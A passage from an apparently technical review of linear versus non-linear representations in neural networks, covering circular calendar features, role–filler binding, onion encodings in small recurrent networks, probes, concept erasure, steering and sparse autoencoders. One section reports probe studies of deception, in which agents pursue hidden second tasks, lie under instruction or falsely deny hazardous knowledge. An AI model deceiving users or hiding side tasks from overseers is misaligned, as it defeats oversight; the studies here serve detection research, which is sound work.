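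Feucht and colleagues used questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, along with plain addition. When the number to be added was no larger than one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the clock questions. At each layer, the researchers applied distributed alignment search to the activation at the last position of the prompt. Just before the MLP in layer 18, flat subspaces held the starting month, day or hour and the number to be added, with interchange-intervention accuracies above 95%. After that MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while a subspace for the answer reached 100%, so the model seems to combine the two inputs in this MLP. A probe detected a circle at the position of the word "August" or "Friday" in every layer, but it did not reliably detect one for the answer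 at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

Moving activations between tasks provided more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. When the model had answered the month question wrongly, 63% of the swaps still produced the right sum, so many of its mistakes occur when it converts the sum back to a month. Copying from addition prompts into the calendar and clock questions produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

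Feucht and colleagues also trained linear probes for the Fourier features using only plain addition. Setting these features to the values for another sum changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours to match. But the values had to be ten times their normal size, which the researchers take as a sign that later layers may also use other information. The additions depended on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, with separate clusters for different periods.

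So the model represents the twelve months as a circle at the position of the month's name, but calculates with circles whose periods suit decimal numbers. A probe would correctly detect the circle of months, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model adds months by moving around it.

The experiment also shows how linear tools can work on a curved encoding. Feucht and colleagues searched only for flat subspaces, with up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition. Copying all the coordinates of a subspace from another input moves the activation directly from one point on the curve to another, so the swap works whatever the curve's shape.

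Finding such a subspace for weekdays reveals little about the encoding's shape, since any seven points fit in six dimensions. Finding one for addition is more informative, because two numbers from 1 to 100 have 199 possible sums, far more than the 16 dimensions allowed. The more important result in both cases is that a swap changed the chosen variable and left the model able to do the rest of the task.

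### Fillers bound to roles

Circles and spirals are arrangements of the values of one variable. An activation may also have to encode each entity's role. "The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words, so adding one fixed vector per word gives the same total for both.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks solve this by binding each thing, which they call a filler, to its role in the sentence. The scheme is called a tensor product representation and dates from earlier work on how vectors can encode structure. Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r. Their product is a table that contains every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r, and the network's representation is the sum of these tables:

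M = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + f_n r_nᵀ.

Suppose that "actor" is (1, 2), "chef" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (1, 1). With the actor as subject and the chef as object, the table has the rows (4, 3) and (3, 1). Swapping the two people gives (4, 1) and (3, 2), so the order is preserved. To find the subject, we can use the vector (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Its dot products with the rows of the first table are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which give the vector for "actor", (1, 2). Such a vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

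This readout is linear, so role–filler binding belongs to the linear family, although it has more structure than a plain sum of concept vectors. A plain sum could also distinguish the two sentences if "actor as subject" and "actor as object" had separate vectors. But then every combination of word and role would need its own concept, and nothing in the encoding would connect the two uses of "actor".

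Zhang and McCoy tested the idea by fitting a model of this form to the activations of trained networks. The model learns vectors for the fillers and roles, adds up their products, and applies a linear map W to bring the result into activation space. On recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six symbols, the fitted activations explained 94% of the variance on average. When the fitted activations replaced the real ones, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. For short sentences with a subject, verb and object, the fitted activations explained more than 90% of the variance in three models that turn a text into a single vector, and more than 60% in three generative language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B.

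The scheme also explains why sums and differences of activations can behave like analogies. Changing the second symbol from 1 to 5 adds the same vector to the activation for "2 1 7" as to the activation for "3 1 0", because the rest of each sum stays the same.

These results do not fully distinguish binding from a plain sum over pairs. If the learned filler vectors are linearly independent, and the role vectors are too, then W can map each filler-role pair to any activation, and the fit is no more restrictive than giving each pair its own vector. Both accounts also predict the same analogies. They differ when a word appears in a role it never had in the fitted model's training data, because only binding then predicts the activation. Zhang and McCoy also specified the fillers and roles by hand and used sentences of a single pattern. With an explained variance of 0.60, up to 40% of the variation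 in the language models' activations may be due to something else.

### One number that holds three digits

Reading a filler from its role requires linearly independent role vectors. Without them, an activation can hold several variables that no linear readout separates.

The number 0.725 contains three digits in one value:

h = d₁/10 + d₂/100 + d₃/1000, with d₁ = 7, d₂ = 2 and d₃ = 5.

In the terms of the previous section, the digits are stored linearly, since each adds a fixed multiple of itself to h, but they are not all linearly readable. The second digit is 2 when h is between 0.02 and 0.03, 0.12 and 0.13, and so on up to 0.92 and 0.93, and a single threshold cannot pick out ten separate intervals. If all thousand combinations are equally likely, the best linear function of h explains 99% of the variance in the first digit, 1% in the second and 0.01% in the third.

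Yet all three digits are easy to recover in order, with each step depending on the previous one. The first digit is the whole part of 10h, which is 7. Subtracting 0.7 leaves 0.025, which gives the second digit, 2. Subtracting 0.02 leaves 0.005, which gives the third digit, 5.

An interchange intervention fails here because there is only one coordinate, and copying it from another number replaces all three digits at once. We can still change the second digit from 2 to 8 by adding (8 − 2)/100 = 0.06, which gives 0.785, but we have to know the digit's current value and its scale.

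### The onion encoding

Csordás and colleagues found a trained network that works in much the same way, with vectors for symbols in place of digits. They studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time and keep everything they retain in a single vector, the state. The type they used, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), updates each neuron of the state by

new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate,

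where the candidate depends on the current symbol and the old state. The gate z lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the candidate enters.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks with 48 to 1,024 neurons to repeat sequences of one to nine symbols drawn at random from a set of 30. A marker followed the last symbol, and the network then had to reproduce the sequence, receiving its own previous output as input at each step. Its state at the end of the sequence therefore had to contain all the information needed to reproduce it. The networks trained on a million sequences and were tested on 5,000 new ones. The smallest reproduced 95% of sequences without error, the next size 97%, and the larger ones almost all.

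They first looked for a separate flat subspace for each position in the sequence, using a form of distributed alignment search that also learns which rotated coordinates belong to which position. For example, if the base sequence is X d Y c and the source sequence is b 4 a 1, copying the subspaces for the first and third positions from source to base should make the network output b d a c. This worked almost perfectly in the largest network and not at all in the two smallest.

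Next they tried a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols. Pairs would be useful to a network that receives its own output as input, because after producing d it can retrieve the stored pair that begins with d. This explained the middle sizes much better, but again not the two smallest.

The behavior of the gates suggests how network size affects the encoding. In the largest network, individual neurons abruptly stop accepting new input, different neurons at different positions, so each position gets its own part of the state. In a network with 64 neurons, all the gates close gradually and together, so each symbol enters the same neurons as the one before it, but at a smaller scale.

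To test this, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector E for each symbol and a scale s for each position j, and replaced one symbol with another by setting

h′ = h + s_j × (E[new] − E[old]), where s_j = gγʲ + βj + b.

The main part of the scale is the exponential term γʲ, and each neuron has its own values of g, γ, β and b. The table gives the accuracy of all three interventions, averaged over five training runs.

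| What the intervention replaces | 48 neurons | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A symbol's vector at the scale of its position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Accuracy at 64 neurons fell from 0.87 to 0.21 when γ and β were both fixed at 1, which prevented the scale from shrinking exponentially from one position to the next.

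Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. They also built a simple model that shows the mechanism. For three symbols with vectors x₁, x₂ and x₃, its state is

h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃.

The first symbol, x₁, dominates, so a classifier can identify it. Feeding x₁ back as input lets the network subtract it, after which x₂ dominates. Each symbol's scale is γ times the previous one's, so all the later scales together add up to less than γ/(1 − γ). This bound must be below the first symbol's scale of 1, so γ must be below 0.5. All five trained versions solved the task perfectly.

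We can describe the simple model as role–filler binding with the roles reduced to the numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.16. These roles are one-dimensional vectors, so no two are linearly independent, and we can't use a vector to read one position without the others. A symbol also has the same direction at every position, so no direction or subspace belongs to one position alone. For example, if c occurs second and third, the state contains both 0.4 and 0.16 times c's vector.

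The onion encoding helps a small network because there are fewer directions to distinguish. It needs only 30, used at different scales, whereas a separate direction for every combination of symbol and position would require a network with 64 neurons to distinguish about 300.

### How strong the evidence for the onion is

A search for subspaces could fail because the search method is weak. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained more networks that did not receive their own output while repeating the sequence, and so had no easy way to peel off layers. With 64 neurons, the subspaces for neighbouring pairs reached an accuracy of 0.95, so the method can find flat subspaces in a network of that size. The check does not show this for 48 neurons, where the network did not learn the task well and none of the three interventions exceeded 0.24.

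Replacing symbols by scale also works in the largest networks, with an accuracy of 0.94 (last row of the table), although these have a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention can imitate the abrupt gates of the large networks by combining neurons with different rates of decay. Whatever the reason, a successful intervention of this kind is not enough to show that a network uses an onion encoding. For the small networks, the case rests on the combination of the gradual gates, the failure of both searches for subspaces, and the drop in accuracy when the scales could not shrink exponentially.

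Probes provide further support. Csordás and colleagues trained several kinds to recover the sequence from the final state of networks with 64 neurons.

| Probe | Networks that receive their own output | Networks that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| MLP | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Recurrent, without its own output as input | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, with its own output as input | 0.98 | 1.00 |
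| Designed to peel off one symbol at a time | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The MLP probe did barely better than the linear one on the onion encoding, even though the state contained nearly all the information. A large enough MLP could carry out the peeling, but training didn't find that solution. A researcher who had tried only a linear probe and an ordinary non-linear one would have had reason to think that the state held no record of the sequence. The successful probes worked through the sequence the way the network does.

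The onion encoding fits the general framework of alignment maps if the maps can be non-linear. Csordás and colleagues define a map that uses the peeling probe to identify the symbols, lists their vectors, and keeps the rest of the state as a final entry. The inverse map multiplies each vector by its position's scale, then adds the results and the final entry together. Replacing one entry in the list has exactly the same effect as their intervention. Because the probe sometimes makes mistakes, the map is only approximately invertible.

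This encoding suits a network that needs the items in order, or in reverse order, but not one that has to look up the fifth item directly. Numerical precision also limits it. At the simple model's rate of decay, the ninth symbol would have a scale of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. In a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so a single neuron could not hold the ninth symbol next to a first symbol of size 1. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless found that networks learned the encoding easily in this format, and they suggest that the networks do so by spreading the information over many redundant neurons.

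### Whether pretrained language models do anything similar

The networks with an onion encoding were small and solved one artificial task. Csordás and colleagues did not test large language models, but argue that such models may face similar pressure because they handle an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream.

Geiger, Harding and Icard stated in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (August 2025) that no one knew of a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. A causal variable here is an intermediate step of a hypothesised algorithm that passes tests such as interchange interventions. They knew of the onion encoding and the early non-linear findings on Othello, but neither involves a pretrained language model. They also knew of the circles, which they class as multi-dimensional linear features.

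*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) takes a different view and describes growing evidence that models use encodings the linear representation hypothesis doesn't cover. Its references include the work on circles and spirals, the onion paper, and three papers from 2026: Feucht and colleagues on calendar arithmetic, Wurgaft and colleagues on steering along curved surfaces of activations, and Bhalla and colleagues on whether sparse autoencoders capture such surfaces.

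Researchers disagree partly about what "linear" excludes. A circle or spiral is not a direction, so it contradicts the claim that every feature is a direction. But if it lies in a flat subspace that holds the variable separately from others, Geiger, Harding and Icard would still count it as linear. The calendar study is consistent with their statement, because all the variables it identified by interchange interventions lay in flat subspaces. Finding a curved surface would contradict the statement only if there were also evidence that no flat subspace isolates the variable, as there was in the small GRUs.

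Most of the exceptions that Lee and colleagues list for pretrained models are circles and spirals. They also list relations for which researchers found no linear map, such as the relation between companies and their chief executives. Failing to find a linear map doesn't show how the models encode these relations, so they aren't known examples of non-linear variables either.

The lack of known examples is weaker evidence than it may seem. As Geiger and colleagues point out, much work on language models assumes that linear transformations will reveal any causal variable that is present. Researchers who search only with linear tools will not find an onion encoding even if there is one. Their search would fail, and they might not report the failure or might explain it in another way.

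One such failure involves addition. A natural algorithm for 27 + 64 adds 7 and 4 and, because the result exceeds 9, carries a one to the tens. If a model stores this carry in a flat subspace, replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. In a 2025 benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found that no rotation achieves this reliably in Llama-3.1-8B, although the model solves over 99% of such sums.

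Sutter and colleagues did get high accuracy with a slightly more flexible map, which follows the rotation with an arbitrary invertible linear map on two coordinates, but they argue that this result does not reveal a real carry variable. The same kind of map could also make the carry signal add or subtract any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. When they deleted the two directions, the share of sums the model solved fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They note that the model may still hold a carry in a non-linear form.

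The model may also have no carry. Feucht and colleagues studied the same model and found that it computes sums on circles, which requires no carry. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 27 and 64 correspond to angles of 252 and 144 degrees. Their sum, 396 degrees, is equivalent to 36 degrees, which gives a last digit of 1. On a circle of period 100, the angles are 97.2 and 230.4 degrees, and their sum of 327.6 degrees corresponds to 91. This procedure never records whether 7 + 4 exceeds 9. If it accounts for most of what the model does, the rotations failed to find a carry because the model does not compute one, and a more powerful non-linear map that did find one would be misleading.

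## Which claims fail when linearity is assumed and false

Researchers use linear probes to conclude that a network does not represent a feature, linear erasure to conclude that they have removed it, steering vectors to conclude that they control it, and sparse autoencoders to list the features a network has. If the feature isn't linear, each of these conclusions can be false even though the measurements behind it are correct. For example, when a linear search for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B fails, the model may have no carry, or it may store one in a form that the search cannot find.

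### "The network does not represent this feature"

When a linear probe fails, researchers can check the result by training a non-linear probe on the same activations. Several groups did this in 2026, and most report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on transcripts in which a model either does or does not state something it has reason to believe is false. They then tested the probes on AI agents carrying out computer tasks. In some runs, the agent was also told to pursue a hidden second task. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user did not ask for, and the probe read the activations at the answer. On the language model Kimi K3, linear probes scored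 0.89 and MLP probes that read the same position scored 0.94. Two other non-linear designs scored 0.98, but they also read more of the text, so non-linearity may not explain the whole gain. On the other large models, all four designs scored within 0.05 of each other.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used linear and MLP probes to predict, before GPT-OSS-20B started to answer a maths problem, whether its majority answer from five attempts would be correct. When they raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, but the MLP probe's fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. They suggest that the information was still present but had become less linear. Their other results fit this explanation less well. At medium effort, the MLP did slightly worse than the linear probe. When the probes instead predicted the share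 of attempts that succeed, the MLP's predictions at high effort had a correlation of 0.11 with the true share, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe's.

In two further studies of deception, more flexible probes gained little or nothing over linear ones. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) used system prompts to make Gemma 3 models answer factual questions honestly or falsely, and both kinds of probe were almost perfect. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four sets of lies that differed from the training data. A probe that could use products of pairs of neuron activations did no better on average than a linear one.

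| What the probe predicts | Model | Linear | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that serve a hidden task | Kimi K3 | 0.89 | 0.94 (MLP) |
| Instructions to answer falsely | Gemma 3, four sizes | 0.998–1.000 | 0.998–1.000 (MLP) |
| Lies unlike those in the training data | Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.47 | 0.42 (quadratic) |
| A correct majority answer in maths | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.64 | 0.76 (MLP) |
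| A programming problem solved within five attempts | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.56 (MLP) |

The third row shows that a linear probe can fail even when the information it is meant to detect is encoded linearly. The original probes averaged 0.47, which is worse than guessing. But Moustafa and colleagues also trained new linear probes on half of each test set, using activations recorded after the question "Was your last response deceptive?", and these averaged 0.93 on the other half. The original probes failed because they had learned from different lies or read different positions, so their low average doesn't show that the model holds no record of its lies. On one set, where models falsely denied hazardous knowledge, the original linear probe scored 0.14 at the earlier layer tested. Reversing its sign would have given 0.86, so even this score is evidence that the activations encode relevant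 information linearly.

Kumar found a similar problem with writing style. Linear probes for the largest Gemma model fell to chance when the model answered in styles such as slang or sarcasm. Adding four styles to the training data raised the average AUROC to 0.983 on four other styles. The original training data had been too narrow, so a more flexible probe was unnecessary.

A linear test can also fail because it is more restrictive than the hypothesis. Kumar rejects the idea that deception has a single direction, because a probe using only the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, scored between 0.61 and 0.80. But any linear probe for two classes classifies an activation by its position along one direction, and Kumar's ordinary linear probes scored at least 0.998. A single direction therefore separated the classes well on this dataset, though it was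 not the direction of greatest variance. That direction may represent the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself, because in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples the model had answered correctly despite its instructions, and the probe scored these just as highly as the real lies.

Some negative results hold when tested with a non-linear probe. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) examined whether CLIP's text encoder keeps the spatial relation described in a caption. In the early layers, an MLP probe scored up to 0.214, higher than a linear probe, but it scored 0.218 when given only an unordered list of the caption's words. By layer 10, the MLP probe no longer outperformed the linear one. Neither probe reached, at any layer, the 0.359 that a linear probe scored on the word list. The paper concludes that the model loses the relation rather than encoding it non-linearly.

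If a linear probe and an MLP probe both fail to recover information, that is better evidence of its absence than a failed linear probe alone, but it still depends on the MLP being able to learn the code. An MLP probe recovered almost nothing from the onion encoding, although a probe that peeled off one symbol at a time recovered nearly everything. Failures of both probes rule out simple encodings that such probes would have learned from the available data, but they don't establish that the information is absent.

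### "We have removed this feature"

Concept erasure edits activations to make a feature unreadable. Researchers use it to stop a system from relying on features such as gender or race, or to test whether a network needs a feature. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a widely used linear method, least-squares concept erasure. It gives every class the same mean activation while minimizing the average squared change to the activations.

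If every class has the same mean activation, no linear predictor can beat the best constant prediction under any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average loss of the individual predictions. Let m be the shared mean, and consider any linear prediction w · h + c from an activation h. Its average loss within a class is at least the loss of the class's average prediction, w · m + c. This number is the same for every class, so predicting it for every input would do at least as well. *LEACE* also proves the converse, that the means must be equal if no linear predictor can beat a constant under any convex loss.

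In the earlier example with four equally likely activations (a, b), the feature is whether a and b have the same sign. The two classes already have the same mean, (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. The product ab still recovers the feature perfectly. If we write "same" as 1 and "different" as −1, the average squared error of a linear prediction w₁a + w₂b + c is

1 + w₁² + w₂² + c².

It is smallest when all three numbers are zero, which means predicting 0 every time.

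The threshold rule "same if a + b > 1" is right for three of the four points, but training a linear probe with a convex loss leads to a constant score instead. Accuracy only counts errors, whereas a convex loss also depends on how large they are. The score a + b − 1 is 1 for the first "same" point, −1 for the two "different" points and −3 for the other "same" point. Logistic loss, the usual loss for a linear probe, is ln(1 + e^−s), where s is the score with its sign reversed for "different" points. It is 0.31 for each of the three correct answers but 3.05 for the error, an average of 0.997. A constant score of 0 has a lower average loss of 0.693.

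*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that one common check on erasure is circular. The check is to train a new linear probe after applying LEACE and see whether its AUROC is 0.5. But LEACE guarantees that an optimally trained logistic probe outputs a constant on the data used to fit the erasure, so it must score exactly 0.5 there. That score is therefore no evidence about new data or about what non-linear probes could recover.

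Linear information can also remain within subgroups. Suppose that 80% of patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of patients without a tube. Let W be 1 for a collapsed lung and Z be 1 for a tube, with 0 otherwise, and let one coordinate of the activation be

x = W − 0.6Z.

The average of x is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for patients with a tube and also 0.2 for patients without one, so no linear predictor that uses only x can predict the tube better than a constant does. But among patients with a collapsed lung, x is 0.4 with a tube and 1 without one, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can use a threshold on x to tell whether a patient has a tube.

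No edit can avoid this while keeping the linear signal for the diagnosis. Even if the tube made no difference to x within each diagnosis, x would still differ on average between patients with and without a tube, because their diagnoses differ. He and colleagues prove this in general for two associated yes-or-no labels. They also found that, after LEACE, chest tubes remained detectable among X-rays with the same diagnosis, and information about facial attributes remained in all four vision models they tested.

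Another difficulty is that the layers after the edit are not linear. *LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which erases the feature at every layer in turn, and cites evidence that networks encode features in linear subspaces to suggest that linear erasure may be enough. So the method relies on the linear representation hypothesis to extend a guarantee about linear predictors to a whole network.

Scrubbing does not remove the feature in the four-point example. If the next layer has the neurons u = ReLU(a + b) and v = ReLU(−a − b), the "same" points become (2, 0) and (0, 2), and both "different" points become (0, 0). The class means now differ, so LEACE removes the variation in u + v. It leaves u − v, which is 2 or −2 for "same" and 0 for "different", so the following layer can recover the feature from |u − v|.

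### Erasing non-linear information

One way to erase non-linear information is to expand the activation before applying a linear method. In the four-point example, we could add ab as a third coordinate and then delete it. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) generalised this idea with kernels, which compute dot products in a larger space without writing out all its coordinates. They erased the feature in that space and trained a small network to turn the result back into an ordinary activation.

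The researchers applied the method to gender in GloVe word vectors. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel recovered gender with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, classifiers with the same kernel and settings as the eraser scored between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel, with an average of 59% for polynomial kernels. But a polynomial classifier with different settings still scored 98%, and an MLP with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel was used for the erasure. The researchers conclude that complete non-linear erasure remains an open problem.

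Erasure can be useful even when it leaves some information behind. Ravfogel and colleagues also measured how strongly male and female names were associated with scientific and artistic fields. Linear erasure reduced this association from 1.56 to about 0.74, as much as the non-linear versions did. This result supports the claim that erasure reduced the association, but not that it removed gender from the vectors.

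Later methods face a similar testing problem. According to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), some erasures appeared to succeed because the test classifiers were hard to train, even though the information was still there. The paper's own tests use the highest accuracy among three MLPs and seven kernel classifiers with different settings. This is a harder test to pass, but another classifier might still recover the information.

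*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) defines perfect erasure as statistical independence, which avoids the choice of classifier. The edited activation must have the same distribution for every value of the feature, and it must be possible to rebuild the original activation from the edited one and the feature's value. In the four-point example, keeping a and deleting b meets both conditions. The remaining number a is equally likely to be 1 or −1 in both classes, so no classifier can recover the feature from a alone, and multiplying a by the feature's value, ab, gives back b.

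Independence is easy to verify for four points but hard for activations with thousands of dimensions and limited examples. Achieving it may also require removing a lot from the activations. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which tries to match the distributions of the classes, found that the feature became steadily harder to recover as its method kept fewer dimensions. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that methods with less non-linear leakage often did worse on the task that the edit was supposed to preserve. Its main claim is therefore limited to better task performance for the same amount of linear leakage, and it does not claim to remove the concept completely.

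### "This vector controls the feature"

Steering by adding a fixed vector assumes that the vector has the same meaning from every starting point. On the idealised circle of weekdays, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The vector from Monday to Thursday is therefore (−1.90, 0.43), and adding it to Monday moves the activation forward by three days. Adding it to Tuesday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is closest in direction to Thursday, although the correct answer is Friday. Adding it to Friday should give Monday, but it gives (−2.80, 0), which is in exactly the opposite direction.

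The vectors that move each of the seven days forward by three average to zero. A researcher using a difference-of-means method would therefore conclude that no vector represents "three days later", but a rotation by 154 degrees performs the shift correctly from every day.

Partial steering is also a problem because the straight line from Monday to Thursday leaves the circle. The two days are 154.3 degrees apart, so the line's midpoint is only cos(77.1°) = 0.22 times as far from the centre as a real day. Its direction is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but its dot product with each is only 0.20, well below the 0.8 threshold for identifying a day. At the midpoint of the arc, both dot products would be 0.90.

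The effect on the output depends on how later layers use the plane. Suppose they multiply each dot product by 5 and apply a softmax to get probabilities.

| Probability of | Midpoint of the straight line | Midpoint of the arc |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday and Wednesday, each | 29% | 48% |
| Monday and Thursday, each | 14% | 2% |
| Other three days, together | 14% | less than 0.1% |

The straight path weakens all the evidence about the day before strengthening it again, while the curved path moves through the days in order.

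A real model may handle unusual points better than the example suggests. In Feucht and colleagues' calendar experiment, the model could still use circular features at ten times their normal distance from the centre, as long as the angle was right. By analogy, the low signal at the midpoint might matter more than how unusual the point is.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a way to predict where steering will fail, by comparing two methods of reading an answer from a middle layer. The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to the layer's activation. The other method first corrects the activation with a trained MLP. If the MLP greatly improves accuracy, the paper interprets this as a sign of non-linear encoding and predicts that steering will probably fail, even though the information is present.

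However, the comparison doesn't isolate non-linearity. An MLP correction would also improve accuracy if the information lay along a direction that a trained linear probe could easily read but that doesn't match the final output step. Comparing the MLP with a linear correction trained on the same data would better test the encoding's form.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) also provides counterexamples to the idea that steering works only if the output step can read the answer. The paper studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. In ten of the 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked although the logit lens could not decode the answer. An MLP probe recovered the answer in five of those ten, but none of the decoders tested recovered it in the other five. A vector can therefore start a computation whose result appears only in later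 layers. Successful steering does not necessarily mean that the answer lies along the vector, and the answer may still be present when steering fails.

### "These are the network's features"

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct curved features accurately while splitting them into pieces. Its decoder adds dictionary directions with positive weights, and training penalises the sum of those weights. If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle, a dictionary with one entry per day reconstructs each day with a single weight of 1. Three evenly spaced directions could also reconstruct the whole circle, but most days would need two of them. Tuesday, for example, would need weights of 1.07 and 0.90, almost doubling the penalty. Training therefore favours the seven separate entries over the three directions.

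With a continuous variable such as the time of day, the number of entries depends on how accurate the reconstruction has to be. Suppose a variable is spread evenly around a circle and the autoencoder uses the nearest of n evenly spaced directions, with the best possible weight. The fraction of variance explained is then

1/2 + (n/4π) sin(2π/n).

| Directions in the dictionary | 4 | 7 | 24 | 100 |
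|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance explained | 0.818 | 0.936 | 0.994 | 0.9997 |

A researcher with a dictionary of 24 entries might reasonably label one "around 3 o'clock" and another "around 4 o'clock". Both labels would be accurate, but the claim "the network has 24 time features" would be false, because the network has one circular variable, which a larger dictionary would split into 100 entries. The angles between entries preserve their order, so a researcher can reconstruct the circle by comparing entries, but not by naming them one at a time. A high fraction of variance explained does not rule out this mistake, because the fraction rises as the dictionary cuts the circle into smaller pieces.

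In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the autoencoder's error vector and over 90% of its length. If the error were random noise, it should not be predictable from the activation. Larger autoencoders also had high error on mostly the same pieces of text as smaller ones. The predictable part of the error could come from linear features that the dictionary has not learned. The rest could come from encodings that are not sums of directions, but the autoencoder's non-linear encoder can produce such errors too.

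*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) tried to separate linear from non-linear structure in the error more directly. An autoencoder with 50,000 entries, trained on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, explained 86.4% of the variance. A second model then predicted the error from a weighted sum of the active entries and from products of pairs of them. The products were meant to capture cases where two concepts together mean something that neither means alone. The correction reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4%, but 95.5% of the correction came from the weighted sum and 4.5% from the products.

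These figures only weakly support Claflin's proposal that networks store combinations of features in a separate, non-linear form. Most of the missing structure was linear in the entries, and Claflin acknowledges that a much larger autoencoder might learn it. The baseline for this comparison also kept only the 250 most active entries, which left more for the correction to recover.

The error affects the model's behaviour. Claflin replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured the change in the model's output probabilities with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The change was about three times as large as the change from adding a random error to the activations. Wes Gurnee had reported ratios from 2 to 4.5 in 2024. With the correction, the ratio fell from 2.99 to 2.1, and almost all the improvement again came from the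 linear part. A small error can therefore contain information that later layers use, and a dictionary that explains 86% of the variance may omit more than 14% of what matters for the output.

Sparse autoencoders can still preserve useful information. Moustafa and colleagues trained linear probes to detect lies in Gemma-2-27B, using either an autoencoder's features or the original activations. When the probes were trained and tested on the same set, both kinds had an average AUROC of 0.77. Their similar scores on the other tests, 0.48 for the features and 0.50 for the activations, are weak evidence of how much information the autoencoder preserves, because both are near chance.

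### What linear results still support

All four claims have narrower versions that remain valid without the linear representation hypothesis.

| Claim that needs a linear encoding | Claim that the result supports anyway |
|---|---|
| The network does not represent the feature | These probes, with this training data, could not find it in this layer |
| We have removed the feature | No linear predictor beats a constant under a convex loss on the data used for the erasure |
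| This vector controls the feature | Adding this vector at these strengths changed the output on the inputs tested |
| These are the network's features | These directions rebuild the activations with the measured accuracy |

A claim based on a successful linear probe needs less narrowing. If the probe predicts a feature on new inputs, a single weighted sum of activations contains information about that feature, even if many other features in the network are non-linear. The probe may still rely on something that is only correlated with the feature, as Kumar's probes may have relied on the instruction to lie, but non-linear probes have the same problem.

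Simple linear readouts often succeed, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that this is because a transformer's architecture constrains its representations in ways that favour such readouts. It also cites evidence that features from sparse autoencoders do not consistently beat simple linear baselines in probing. If this theory is right, researchers have a better reason than convenience to use linear methods.

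Linear probes also need less data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes for social bias in 72 settings, covering six models and four kinds of bias, with 300 examples each. The linear probe's AUROC was higher by a median of 0.015 than an MLP's and 0.068 than a kernel classifier's. The MLP beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four settings. Linear probes detected bias in 69 of the 72 settings, compared with 53 for MLPs and 46 for kernel classifiers.

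With so few examples, replacing a linear probe with a more flexible one would have led to more false claims that information was absent, because the flexible probe often missed information that the linear one found. The paper recommends trying a non-linear probe only where the linear probe scores measurably below what the paper's theory predicts. A low score alone is not a sufficient reason to try one, because noisy labels or a weak signal can limit every probe.

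## Why a successful unrestricted probe proves little

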